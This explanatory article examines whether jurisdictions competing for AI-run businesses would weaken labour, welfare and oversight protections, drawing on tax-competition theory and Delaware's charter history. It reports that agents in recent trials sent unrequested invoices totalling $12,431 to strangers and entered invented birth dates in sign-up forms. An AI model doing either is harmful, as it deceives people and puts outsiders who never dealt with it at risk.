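# Regulatory races to the bottom among jurisdictions hosting AI-run enterprises

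## What a race to the bottom is and what an AI-run enterprise is

A race to the bottom happens when governments lower taxes or weaken rules in response to one another, until all have lower taxes or weaker rules than they would prefer if they acted together. People have applied the phrase to company law, corporate tax, pollution and wages. Businesses run by artificial intelligence again raise the question of whether governments that all want to protect their residents could end up protecting them less, because each fears losing capital that AI manages.

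"Government" here covers any jurisdiction, meaning a country, state, province or city that sets its own taxes or rules, such as Ireland or Delaware. A protection is a rule or benefit that shields people at some cost to business, such as a minimum wage. Protections become part of the competition between governments because a business choosing between two otherwise similar places saves money in the one with fewer protections.

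*AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, an opinion piece in Inference Magazine, gives one reason to expect AI to make races to the bottom worse. Headquarters, management teams and shareholders partly tie today's companies to a place. If AI agents do more of the work, a larger share of a firm's labour can move from one data centre to another. The piece also asserts that a race to the bottom follows wherever firms have a wide choice of jurisdiction. That claim is about how governments behave, and it could be wrong even if AI firms become as mobile as the piece predicts.

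### Two governments and one pool of capital

Suppose two jurisdictions, East and West, have the same protection, and residents in each value it at 4 points a year. Each also hosts businesses that bring in 6 points a year in taxes, fees and jobs. Those businesses all move to whichever place is cheaper. If East drops the protection and West keeps it, East ends up with all 12 points of business and West with none. If both drop it, no business has a reason to move, and each still has its 6 points.

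| | West keeps the protection | West drops it |
|---|---|---|
| East keeps the protection | East 10, West 10 | East 4, West 12 |
| East drops it | East 12, West 4 | East 6, West 6 |

If West keeps the protection, East gets 10 points by keeping it too and 12 by dropping it. If West drops it, East gets 4 by keeping it and 6 by dropping it. East gets 2 points more by dropping the protection in both cases, and the same is true for West. So both drop it and end with 6 each, when they could have had 10 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

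This can happen even when both governments care about their residents, take no bribes and understand the numbers. Both count the 4 points that residents lose, and both would gladly sign a treaty to keep the protection. But East cannot rely on a mere promise from West, because West would gain 2 points by breaking it. A fall in protections does not by itself prove a race, since a government that thinks a rule is bad would scrap it even without a rival.

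In this example, the race starts only when the business that would move is worth more than the protection. Suppose that only 3 of each side's 6 points can move, because the other businesses need local customers or land. East would then gain 3 points by undercutting West but lose a protection worth 4, so it does better to keep the protection whatever West does. AI could make a race more or less likely. Software managers may make more business movable, which raises the reward for undercutting. But an enterprise with hardly any employees brings few jobs, so a government has less reason to give up a protection to attract it.

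The table is also based on the assumptions that rules affect where capital goes, that governments respond to their rivals' rules, that they respond by loosening their own, and that each would prefer a common floor, a minimum that all must keep. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice.

### What a jurisdiction can win

In the example, a business was located entirely in East or West. A real company can put its charter, its reported profit and its physical plant in different countries, and a jurisdiction may compete for any of them.

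A charter is the legal act that creates a company under one jurisdiction's company law, wherever the company operates. A business can hold a Delaware charter without a shop, office or employee in the state. Delaware has about a million residents and nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (a list of the largest US companies), according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The state collects fees and taxes from registration. The business professor Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, puts them at around a quarter of the state's budget, while Inference Magazine puts them at about a third of its revenue. On either figure, Delaware would lose a lot of revenue if companies registered elsewhere.

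A corporate group can shift its reported profit to a low-tax country without moving its programmers or customers. It lets a subsidiary there own its software and has its other subsidiaries pay to use it. Inference Magazine names Ireland, the Netherlands and some Caribbean islands as places that offered such loopholes, some of which international treaties are now closing.

Physical plant means shops, factories and data centres. It brings jobs, takes up land and draws power, and it is the hardest of these things to move once built. An online retailer could hold a Delaware charter, report its profit in Ireland, rent its servers in Norway and sell to people in Brazil.

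Governments make different offers to attract company charters, reported profit and physical plant. To attract charters, a state offers accommodating company law, which can mean less disclosure and weaker duties for the people in charge. To attract reported profit, it offers low tax rates and gives up revenue that might have paid for welfare. To attract plant, it may offer a subsidy, cheap electricity or looser rules on labour and pollution. Proof that companies readily move their charters is therefore weak evidence that they would move a factory.

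### What counts as an AI-run enterprise

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as sending emails, placing orders and paying bills. An AI-run enterprise is a business in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions without routine human approval, whoever owns it. A rough test is whether the business would keep ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers if nobody checked on it for a week.

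Most firms that use AI would fail that check, including an insurer whose staff approve claims that a model has assessed. Delivery platforms are harder to classify. Davis reports that DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees, and that such platforms use algorithms to hire, evaluate, pay and fire drivers. Software manages nearly all the labour there, but human executives and thousands of staff still run the company, so it falls outside the definition.

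Davis considers a more extreme case, an "algorithmic corporation" with no employees. This idea is narrower because a business can hand its management to AI and still employ people on the shop floor.

### What exists in late 2026

Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, is such a business. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company put an agent called Luna in charge, gave it a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and told it to set up a profitable shop. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock of books, candles and games, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates by email and telephone. In August, Luna ran on Anthropic's model Claude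 Sonnet 4.6. A photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December a screen in the shop listed the model as Claude Fable 5.2.

*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, responds to sceptics who had asked for logs. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Luna's account of its own independence is doubtful evidence, and one episode suggests more human involvement than the post does. Over several months, an employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Stan describes how Andon Labs stepped in, told Luna to look up its own rules and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation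 and carried it out, though headlines about an AI firing a human left out most of these details.

The shop had made sales by August but no profit. Trials with several models at once have had similar results. In the newest, Andon Labs had three leading models start five online businesses each on November 30, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that every business got $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a payment system, web hosting and email. All fifteen lost money. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Anthropic's agents made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per business. OpenAI's sold nothing and lost an average of $89 per business, and Google's made one sale and lost an average of $256. These losses exclude computing costs. But few human founders would turn a profit in their first 77 hours, so the trial is weak evidence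 about what the same models could do in a year.

Another company, Bottleneck Labs, published a harsher result in September, after giving seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) records 2,797 emails and no revenue from customers. Two of the agents sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work nobody had ordered. The company voided the invoices, but they matter here because they put people at risk who neither owned nor worked for the businesses.

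Agents that take over an existing business may do better than agents that start from nothing. According to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), the San Francisco start-up Skyfall AI bought three small digital businesses and put a network of agents in charge of them. Monthly revenue at one rose by 127.7 percent. At another it was still 3 percent below its level at purchase, and the third business was too new to judge. The figures come from Skyfall and measure revenue, not profit. A human owner also sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, so these businesses are borderline cases of an AI-run enterprise.

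Simple businesses suit the agents best. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs judged its agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. In June 2026, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he didn't "actually think humans can do much better" with that machine. Petersson has a product to promote, but he also conceded that shops and cafés are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators.

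AI-run enterprises exist, but they are tiny, so governments have not yet had a large pool of their capital to compete for. Even so, Delaware officials are already considering a draft law that would let AI agents serve as a company's legal managers.

### What still needs people

Each of these businesses has a human owner or a human-owned company behind it that put up the money and bears the losses. People also have to sign agreements for the businesses. Andon Labs holds the shop's lease and formally employs everyone who works there. Faisal reports that in Andon Labs's December trial, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra refused to agree to website terms for the businesses it ran, and it asked people for help 21 times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon got further alone, partly by twice entering invented birth dates in sign-up forms. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. The forms are designed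 for people with a date of birth, so an agent can only stop, ask for help or enter a false date.

These businesses also need people for physical work. At Andon Market, human attendants greet customers and restock shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs' café in Sweden needs a barista because, as Petersson joked to Lichtenberg, coffee makers have no software interface for an agent to use.

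Some of these needs tie a business to a place more than others. An owner can live on another continent, and a signatory can often sign from there too, but a barista has to work in the shop. A shop with a lease and two full-time staff will not leave San Francisco over a change in the tax rate, whatever software manages it. A website that sells permit reports to builders could move its charter and servers to another jurisdiction without its customers noticing.

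### The protections at stake

The protections in question concern labour, welfare and oversight. One labour protection is the minimum wage, which the US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 guarantees to employees but not to contractors. Davis gives this as part of the reason companies have shifted towards contractors. Unemployment benefit is a welfare protection that the state funds largely through taxes and contributions. Oversight means that public officials can see what a business does and step in. For example, Sweden's labour authorities inspected the Andon Labs café, which passed.

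An enterprise with two employees would save little from a lower minimum wage, but it might save a good deal from a lower tax on profits and even more from not being required to have a human approve its decisions. This suggests that competition for AI-run business would put pressure on welfare and oversight before wages. But Davis argues that an AI-run company could hire large numbers of contractors through an app and use data on each of them to offer the lowest pay that person would accept. Labour law would matter a great deal to such a company, which is a reason to doubt that wages would come later.

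Davis quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who holds that competition for charters, together with the ease of moving a company's registration, makes it "virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control of entities." Davis is less pessimistic and lists measures governments could take, including a broader legal definition of an employee and company laws that bar non-human owners. The broader definition would be harder to avoid, because labour law binds whoever hires workers in a place, regardless of where the company is registered. A company could escape a bar on non-human owners by taking out a charter somewhere else.

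## The economic theory of governments competing for capital

In the example of East and West, competition left both jurisdictions worse off, but some economists have argued that competition leaves jurisdictions better off. They reason that if people and firms can leave, a government that charges too much or offers too little will lose them. Which view is right depends on a few conditions, most importantly what else a government can tax.

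### The case for competition

The optimistic view began with a problem about public goods, such as parks and policing, which many people enjoy together. Residents have a reason to understate how much a new park is worth to them and enjoy it at other people's expense, so a government cannot easily learn how much to provide. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people reveal what they want from local government when they choose where to live. A family that cares about schools, for example, picks a town with good schools and the taxes to pay for them. If there are enough towns, everyone gets something close to the services they would have bought in a market.

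This requires strong assumptions. People must be able to move freely, know what every town charges and provides, and have many towns to choose from. Nobody can be tied to a place by a job, so Tiebout supposed that everyone lives on dividends. No town's services can help or harm its neighbours. Each town must also have a best size, set by something that cannot grow, such as a beach, and towns below that size try to attract residents while towns above it try to lose them. Tiebout accepted that real people are neither perfectly informed nor perfectly mobile, and that weak law enforcement in one town hurts neighbouring towns.

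Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, later proved a rigorous version of Tiebout's result, but only under assumptions that make local public goods essentially private ones. When Bewley relaxed those assumptions, some examples had no stable outcome, and others had a stable outcome from which a planner could make some residents better off without making anyone worse off.

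Tiebout wrote about households, but other economists extended the idea to firms in the 1970s. In their version, a town charges each firm a tax equal to the cost of the roads, police and other services it uses. One more firm then brings the town no net gain, so the town has no reason to attract firms with a tax below that cost.

Oates and Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), added rules to the analysis. In their model, each jurisdiction sets a tax on capital and an environmental standard, and more capital means higher wages. Suppose a stricter smoke limit would drive away enough capital to cost each worker $200 a year in wages. Residents would vote for the limit if they valued the cleaner air at more than $200 a year, and against it if they valued it at less. Oates and Schwab found that where workers are alike and the majority decides, jurisdictions set no tax on capital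 beyond the cost of services and choose the environmental standard that is best for society as a whole.

If the smoke limit drives capital to another jurisdiction, that jurisdiction gets no windfall, because it does not tax the capital either. So nobody outside the first jurisdiction has a stake in its decision, unless the smoke drifts across the border or governments need to tax capital to pay for public services.

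### A tax on capital that can leave

In 1986 George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski, and separately John Douglas Wilson, published models in which governments need to tax capital. In *Theories of Tax Competition* (1999), Wilson presents the Zodrow and Mieszkowski model as the basic one in the field. In that model, each government pays for public services by taxing the capital inside its borders. It considers only the welfare of its own residents, who do not move but can invest their savings anywhere.

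A simple version needs only a little algebra. Take N identical jurisdictions. One that has capital k produces output of

ak − bk²/2

so one more unit of capital adds a − bk. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, and b measures how quickly the gain shrinks. The total amount of capital is fixed and averages K per jurisdiction. Residents of each jurisdiction own K and can invest it anywhere. Finally, a unit of public revenue is worth L units of private income. If L is 1.5, residents get as much from a clinic that costs $1 million as they would from $1.5 million in their own pockets.

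Investors move their capital until it earns the same return after tax everywhere. If that return is r and the local tax on each unit of capital is t, then a − bk − t = r. Averaging over all the jurisdictions gives r = a − bK − T, where T is the average tax. Putting the two together gives the capital in any one jurisdiction:

k = K + (T − t)/b

A jurisdiction that taxes more than average has less capital than average. The smaller b is, the more strongly capital responds to taxes and the larger this shortfall is.

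Suppose all the jurisdictions start with the same tax and one raises its own slightly. For each unit of the increase, the average tax rises by 1/N, and the return that investors earn everywhere falls by 1/N. The jurisdiction loses (N−1)/(Nb) units of capital. Its residents lose K(N−1)/N in wages, because they have less capital to work with, and K/N in income from their savings, for a total loss of K.

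The government would collect K more in revenue for each unit of the increase if no capital left. Because some does leave, it collects K − t(N−1)/(Nb). It keeps raising the tax until the extra revenue, multiplied by L, is worth no more than the K that residents lose. Solving for t gives the tax on which every jurisdiction settles:

t = ((L−1)/L) × bK × N/(N−1)

Here are some values for L = 1.5.

| Number of jurisdictions | Tax if bK = 0.3 | Tax if b is half as large |
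|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.056 |
| Very many | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Adding competitors lowers the tax, but after the first few, each additional one makes little difference. Halving b halves the tax for any number of competitors. If AI-run enterprises can move more easily than factories, b is smaller for them. The tax stays above zero in every row, so the "bottom" of this race is a positive tax that is too low.

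To see why the tax rate is too low, suppose two jurisdictions both tax at 0.20 and K is 1. If one raises its rate to 0.21 alone, it loses 1.7 percent of its capital. Its revenue rises by 0.0065, which is worth 0.0098 to its residents, but their private income falls by 0.0100. This leaves them slightly worse off, so the government stays at 0.20. The other jurisdiction would gain about 0.005 from the capital that arrived, but the first government ignores that gain because it goes to someone else's residents. If both raise their rates to 0.21 together, no capital moves, and residents in each place pay 0.010 more and get additional services worth 0.015.

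In this version, governments would keep gaining from joint tax increases until the tax took the whole return on capital, because L and the total amount of capital never change. In practice, L falls as revenue grows because governments meet the most urgent public needs first, and people may save less when taxes are high. Wilson notes that a variable supply of savings reduces the problem but does not remove it.

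The same numbers can illustrate how a race might unfold. Suppose both governments start with a tax of 0.40 and, once a year, simultaneously choose the best tax given what the other charged the year before. With two jurisdictions, the best reply is 0.12 plus two-fifths of the rival's tax. Both taxes fall to 0.28 in the first year, 0.232 in the second and 0.213 in the third, and eventually settle at 0.20. The race stops because each government matches only two-fifths of its rival's previous cut.

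### Why the two theories disagree

If L is 1, the formula gives a tax of zero, as in Oates and Schwab's model. L would be 1 if governments could raise all the money they wanted without driving anything away, for instance by charging every resident the same fixed sum. They would then spend until the last dollar of public services was worth exactly a dollar, and would not tax capital. As Wilson says, there would be no tax competition problem if governments could charge residents this way, but they rarely can. Many people think it unfair to charge rich and poor the same amount, and Margaret Thatcher's attempt to do so in Britain helped end her time as prime minister.

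In a 1991 model by Sam Bucovetsky and Wilson, small jurisdictions tax wages but not capital, and they still provide too few public services. A higher wage tax leads people to work less, so firms want less capital. Some of that capital goes to neighbouring jurisdictions and raises wages there, a benefit that the jurisdiction raising the tax again ignores. A zero tax on capital therefore does not show whether competition is harmless.

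Competition can also change what governments spend money on. Michael Keen and Maurice Marchand argued in 1997 that competing governments spend too much on things that make capital more productive and too little on things that only residents enjoy. A new port attracts investors in a way that a home for the elderly does not. This is a more direct worry for welfare protections than the overall level of tax, because a government could keep its budget intact and still shift spending towards business.

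All this assumes that governments spend money well. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1980 that governments left to themselves grow too large, and that competition protects taxpayers. For example, if officials value a unit of revenue at 1.5 but waste so much that residents get only 0.8 from it, residents gain when competition pushes the tax down. Wilson points out that it is difficult to tell from data which view is right. Both predict that more competition makes government smaller, and they disagree only about whether that is good.

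Competition can help even a well-run country attract investment. Once a company has built an oil pipeline, the government has an incentive to tax away all the profit. The company can foresee this, so it may never build. In a 1998 model by Eckhard Janeba, a company builds spare capacity in two countries so that it can switch output to the cheaper one. Each government then has to keep its tax down, so the company is willing to invest.

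### Why small jurisdictions undercut large ones

Real jurisdictions differ in size, and the small ones have more to gain from a low tax. Suppose a small country has a tax base of 1 and a large one has a tax base of 9. Both tax at 20 percent, and a gap of two percentage points moves 5 percent of the higher-tax country's base to the other. If the small country cuts its rate to 18 percent, it loses 0.02 on its own base and collects 0.081 on what arrives from the large one. If the large country makes the same cut, it loses 0.18 and gains 0.009. So only the small country cuts its rate.

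In 1993, Ravi Kanbur and Michael Keen modeled tax competition between two countries whose residents can cross the border to shop. Each government sets the tax rate that brings in the most revenue, and in equilibrium the smaller country has the lower rate. According to Agrawal's *Limits to Competition* (2024), Keen and Kai Konrad later showed that the model fits any tax base that taxpayers can shift at some cost. One example is the paper profits that companies move between subsidiaries. Keen and Konrad's *The theory of international tax competition and coordination* covers both this profit shifting and the movement of productive capital.

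Small jurisdictions also undercut large ones when the capital is physical. A tax rise in a large jurisdiction lowers the return investors can get anywhere, so less of its capital leaves, and the large jurisdiction ends up with the higher tax. If the difference in size is big enough, people in the small jurisdiction are better off than they would be without tax competition, so it would not sign a treaty to end the race.

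Agrawal uses an extended version of the shopping model, with two jurisdictions of equal size and a third that may be larger or smaller, to compare ways of limiting competition. If two are small and one is large, a minimum tax high enough to matter raises revenue in all three. If two are large and one is small, all three gain only when the sizes are fairly close. Otherwise the small one loses, because the minimum takes away its advantage.

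Making all rates equal has limited value, because competition between identical jurisdictions already produces equal rates that are too low. In Agrawal's model, total revenue is highest when only some of the jurisdictions jointly set a common rate. This is because the group can choose any rate that suits it, while proposals for a minimum or a single rate for everyone usually stay within the range that competition has already produced.

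But such groups are hard to hold together, since each member wants to undercut the others while they keep their taxes high. Eichner and Pethig (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Capital Tax Coordination*, looked for groups in the Zodrow and Mieszkowski model that no member would want to leave. They always found a rather small one, which did little to reduce the harm. A group of all countries held together only in some cases.

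### If a floor covers only one rule

In the United States, debate about races to the bottom has often focused on pollution. A 1982 article hosted by the Cato Institute compared the states to players in a prisoner's dilemma that might have to accept a tradeoff between jobs and clean air "that none would have chosen without such competition." This became a standard argument for national environmental laws. The law professor Richard Revesz attacked it in 1992.

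Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, restated the case against the race-to-the-bottom argument and answered critics of that case. A state that competes for industry is selling the right to locate there. People usually welcome competition between sellers, so those who object to it here have to explain why this case is different. Revesz cited Oates and Schwab's model, in which competing states choose the right standard. He accepted that their result can fail, for example when larger plants are cheaper to run or when one firm is big enough to bargain with the state. But in some of those cases the state's rules are too strict, and the remedy would be a national limit on how strict they can be.

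His last point would hold even if there were a race. If national law stops states from competing through pollution rules, they can compete through other rules or through taxes. For example, a state that can no longer attract factories with lax smoke limits could weaken its workplace safety rules, or cut taxes and spend less on schools. Revesz concluded that to end the race, the national government would have to take over every decision about regulation and taxes.

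Wilson makes the general point that governments that coordinate one policy may compete harder through another. Economists have also found this in models that don't involve pollution. Helmuth Cremer and Firouz Gahvari showed in 1996 that if two countries agree on tax rates, they may compete by auditing less often. This is a serious difficulty for people who want to protect workers from competition for AI-run business, because a wage floor might only move the pressure to welfare benefits or oversight.

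Four legal scholars published replies to Revesz in 1996 and 1997. One reply, Swire's *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, agreed that competition can make rules too strict as well as too lax, since states also try to keep out facilities that nobody wants nearby. But Swire doubted that states weigh benefits and harms correctly, because jobs and tax revenue are easy to count, while the harm from pollution is hard to measure and may take years to appear. Industry groups are also well organised. On interest groups, Revesz replied that industry can outspend ordinary citizens in Washington too.

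The trouble with measurement also weakens Revesz's point about floors. When a state relaxes a smoke limit, the damage to people's lungs doesn't appear in any budget. When it cuts taxes, the lost revenue appears in its accounts the next year. Voters and legislators are more likely to notice the lost revenue, so they may stop cutting sooner. The value of a relaxed rule also varies by rule and by firm. A smelter might save millions from a lax smoke limit but very little from a shorter notice period for dismissals. So a floor under one rule probably moves some, but not all, of the pressure elsewhere.

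Revesz's appeal to Oates and Schwab works only if states do not need to tax capital. If they do, every new factory brings in revenue, and a state may accept dirtier air to get that revenue. Wilson reviewed the models of environmental competition and concluded that whether they produce a race to the bottom depends critically on which taxes and subsidies governments can use.

### Changes that only look like a race

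If ten countries shorten the notice that employers must give before dismissing someone, all within five years, they may be in a race to the bottom. Alternatively, one country may have tried it, unemployment fell, and the other nine copied a policy that seemed to work. In that case, they would have made the change even if investors could not move capital across borders, and countries that compete for different investors might copy it too.

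Parties with similar beliefs may instead have won elections in all ten. The timing would help to show this, because each change would follow an election at home rather than a change abroad. Lobbying could also explain the changes, for example if hotel owners had pressed for shorter notice. A beach hotel cannot move, so its owner's influence comes from donations and contacts. But lobbying is hard to separate from a race, because companies that could move, or claim they could, threaten to leave when they lobby.

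Voters can produce a similar pattern without any capital moving. If they judge their government by comparing its taxes with those next door, a cut in one place puts pressure on politicians in the other. Pollution that crosses borders can also lead to weak rules, even when no one is competing for investment. Revesz gives the example of tall chimneys, which carry smoke away from the state that would otherwise have to meet air quality standards. The United States had two chimneys higher than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

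To tell a race from these other explanations, researchers can look at which places a government responds to. In a race, it should react most to places that compete with it for investors, and less to places that merely share its politics. The best evidence comes from policy changes in one place that were not caused by conditions it shares with its rival. If a court strikes down a tax in one state and a rival then cuts its own, neither shared ideology nor a common recession is a likely explanation.

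### The four tests

The example of East and West rested on four assumptions, and a real case is a race to the bottom only if all four hold.

1. Capital responds to rules. Firms, profits or registrations have to leave when taxes or protections become costlier, and in numbers large enough to matter. In the model, this means that b is small.
2. Governments respond to rivals. A government has to change its own taxes or rules because a competitor changed theirs.
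3. The response is downward. Governments have to answer by cutting taxes or weakening protections, and not by tightening rules or offering better roads and courts.
4. Each government would prefer a common floor. It has to be willing to keep a higher tax or a stronger protection if its rivals were bound to do the same.

Governments sometimes cut taxes because they fear firms will leave, even when hardly any would. If they treated rules the same way, rules would fall even though few firms would move, and better information might be enough to stop it. Governments might also do nothing when firms do move readily, perhaps because little revenue is at stake.

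The fourth test is the hardest to check because it concerns what governments would do in a hypothetical situation. Support for a treaty is some evidence, though a government can back one in public while hoping it fails. A small jurisdiction that gains from undercutting others will often fail the test because it does not want a floor. The competition may still leave its larger neighbours worse off, but they cannot expect it to agree to a floor unless they pay or pressure it.

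## Delaware and the competition for company charters

US states have competed for company charters since the 1880s, so there is a long record to check against the four tests. A charter is also one of the easiest things for a business to move. The company files some papers, its shareholders usually vote, and no employee has to relocate. The claimed influence of this competition on company law is called the Delaware effect, and legal scholars have argued for fifty years about whether it strips shareholders of protection or gives them better law.

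### How New Jersey won and lost the business

New Jersey was the first state to take the lead. In 1888 it began rewriting its company law to suit big business, and it soon let one company own shares in others. The owners of competing firms could then combine them under a single New Jersey charter and still operate nationwide. In return, the state collected incorporation fees and franchise taxes, which are annual charges for keeping a charter. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (1989) describes this exchange and its role in the wave of mergers at the turn of the century.

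Delaware copied New Jersey's law in 1899. Samuel Arsht wrote in his history of Delaware company law that a small group of people "perceived the possibilities of large revenues" if they could get new businesses to incorporate there (quoted in Tabler, *How Delaware Became a Corporate Tax Haven*).

As long as the two laws were alike, companies had little reason to leave New Jersey. But voters elected Woodrow Wilson governor in 1910, and in 1913 the state passed seven laws against monopolies, nicknamed the "seven sisters". It repealed them within five years. By then, according to CalCorporateLaw's *SB 75 May Prove To Be Delaware's Seven Sisters* (2015), companies had left for Delaware, and New Jersey never recovered. The 1989 article attributes the change to New Jersey's changing economy. Both explanations may be right, since a state with other sources of revenue risks less when it offends the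 companies it charters.

These early charters affected people who owned no shares, because a combination of competitors could raise prices for customers in every state. On the standard view, New Jersey's example led other states to weaken their antimonopoly laws to avoid losing tax revenue. Lamoreaux, in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations*, contrasts that view with Herbert Casson's contemporary reporting that several southwestern states were winning their fight against the big combinations. If Casson was right, a state could still act against a company that did business there, whatever New Jersey allowed.

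### What a charter decides

Courts follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the chartering state alone governs relations among a company's shareholders, directors and officers (Buccola 2018, *Opportunism and Internal Affairs*). The company's dealings with everyone else fall under the ordinary rules about which state's law applies. For contracts, injuries and taxes, that is usually the law of the place where the activity occurs, according to Open Casebook's *Choice of Entity*.

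If a company has a Delaware charter and a warehouse in California, Delaware law determines whether its shareholders can sue the directors over a bad merger. California law sets the warehouse workers' minimum wage, the tax on business done in the state, and the rights of a Californian whose new heater, bought from the company, catches fire. If the company moves its charter to Nevada, only the shareholders' rights change.

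New York's highest court applied the doctrine in 2025 in *Ezrasons, Inc. v. Rudd*. A New York firm that held Barclays shares indirectly had sued dozens of the bank's current and former directors and officers on the bank's behalf. English law allows only shareholders on the company's official register to bring such a suit. The court held that English law applied because Barclays is an English company, so the suit failed.

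Cannataro noted that New York's legislature could override the internal affairs doctrine with a clear enough statute. California law applies some of the state's own rules to companies chartered elsewhere that have strong ties to it. In 2005, Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply that law to a merger of a Delaware company based largely in California, and used Delaware's voting rules instead (Kirkland & Ellis, *Delaware Supreme Court Holds California Corporate Long-Arm Statute Violates Internal Affairs Doctrine*, 2005). Sterk argues in *Internal Affairs Revisited* that courts should now treat the doctrine more flexibly, partly because companies have been moving to states that defer more to managers.

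Buccola explains the doctrine by arguing that shares cross borders more easily than people do. If each shareholder's home state set the rules, shares would flow to the states with the strongest rights to take money out, and companies could not keep their capital. A worker or customer who wanted another state's law would have to move there.

Because of this division, a race for charters cannot directly lower a minimum wage, an unemployment benefit or a safety standard. But it can hurt outsiders when a company cannot pay for harm it has done. Owners normally risk only the money they put in, so someone with a $500,000 claim against a company that has $1,000 may collect almost nothing. Other states can sometimes override this limit on owners' liability. Buccola cites a 1901 case in which the US Supreme Court let California hold the shareholders of a Colorado mining company liable for debts it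 had run up in California.

### Race to the bottom or race to the top

The modern debate began with two law professors, William Cary in 1974 and Ralph Winter in 1977. Both assumed that companies can move their charters cheaply and that states want the fees. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano 2014) explains that they disagreed about whose wishes the states were trying to satisfy. Cary thought managers choose the state, so states write laws that suit managers at shareholders' expense, which he called a "race for the bottom". Winter replied that investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers can exploit them. Such a company finds it harder to raise money and may fail, or a buyer may take it over and replace the managers. To keep their jobs, managers therefore choose laws that shareholders like, and states race to the top by offering those laws.

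Winter's argument is weaker when one person controls the votes. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a company's shares, but those shares carry 60 percent of the votes. The founder sells the company a building for $50 million more than it is worth. The founder gains $50 million and loses $5 million as a shareholder, and the other shareholders lose $45 million. No buyer can take over the company without the founder's consent. If investors had foreseen the deal when the company first sold shares, they would have paid less, and the founder would have borne the cost. But if the company moves to a more lenient state years later, the investors have already paid for their shares.

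Romano agrees with Winter and adds that the costs and benefits of company law fall almost entirely on managers and shareholders. Oates and Schwab's favourable result also required that one jurisdiction's choices not harm outsiders. Much of company law concerns matters such as votes and directors' duties, which do not directly affect outsiders, but the early monopolies and companies that cannot pay their victims are exceptions.

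### Share prices and company values

Researchers have tested Cary's view by comparing a company's share price after it announces that it will change its state of incorporation with the price they would have expected without the news. Romano lists eight such studies. All found that prices rose by more than expected, though in two the result was only marginally significant, and the average gain was 1.28 percent. Companies often announce new business plans at the same time, which could also affect the price, but Romano checked for this in 1985 and found no significant difference between moves made for different business reasons.

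Lucian Bebchuk, a leading critic of state competition, objected that Delaware's law could be good for shareholders overall and still contain harmful rules. Romano answered that the overall effect is what matters. The studies are also limited because they compare one state's law with another's. If a company's share price rises when it moves from Ohio to Delaware, investors prefer Delaware's law to Ohio's, but both laws might be weaker than they would be without competition between states.

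Robert Daines (2001) compared Delaware companies with others from 1981 to 1996 using Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. After Daines adjusted for investment opportunities and other influences, the ratio was 5 percent higher for Delaware companies, and the difference was significant in 12 of the 16 years. For a company with a market value of $150 million, 5 percent is $7.5 million.

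Guhan Subramanian (2004) repeated the comparison for 1991 to 2000. The difference shrank to 2.8 percent, and in the last few years it was no longer significant. Romano suggests that other states may have caught up with Delaware, or that Delaware companies lost an advantage when takeovers became rarer in the late 1990s. The samples also differed, since Daines included only companies with at least five years of data. Neither study can rule out that better companies choose Delaware in the first place. If other states did catch up by adopting Delaware's better rules, the shrinking difference would support Winter's argument.

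### Laws against takeovers

Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2003) found better evidence for Cary. States seemed to win charters by protecting managers from hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them. In Winter's argument, the threat of such a takeover keeps managers honest. Bebchuk and Cohen compared where public companies held their charters with each state's anti-takeover laws. They estimated that a state with all the standard anti-takeover laws kept the charters of 49 percent of its local companies, compared with 23 percent for a state with none.

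Cause and effect could also run the other way, with a large number of locally chartered companies leading a state to pass more antitakeover laws. Romano reports that a local company expecting a hostile bid, or a chamber of commerce acting for it, typically asked for these laws. Delaware, which had the most charters to lose, was late to adopt them and chose milder versions. When Pennsylvania passed an especially harsh law, share prices fell, and investors pressed managers until most of the state's public companies opted out.

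Legislators also feared that a successful buyer would move the headquarters or close local plants. Some states passed laws to help local employers chartered in other states, although this brought in no new charters. These laws weakened shareholders but may have protected workers.

### Whether other states compete at all

In 2002 Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued that most states hardly compete for charters. Unlike Delaware, other states did not charge high fees or set up expert courts for company disputes. Their officials showed little interest in attracting charters, and the states had too little to gain.

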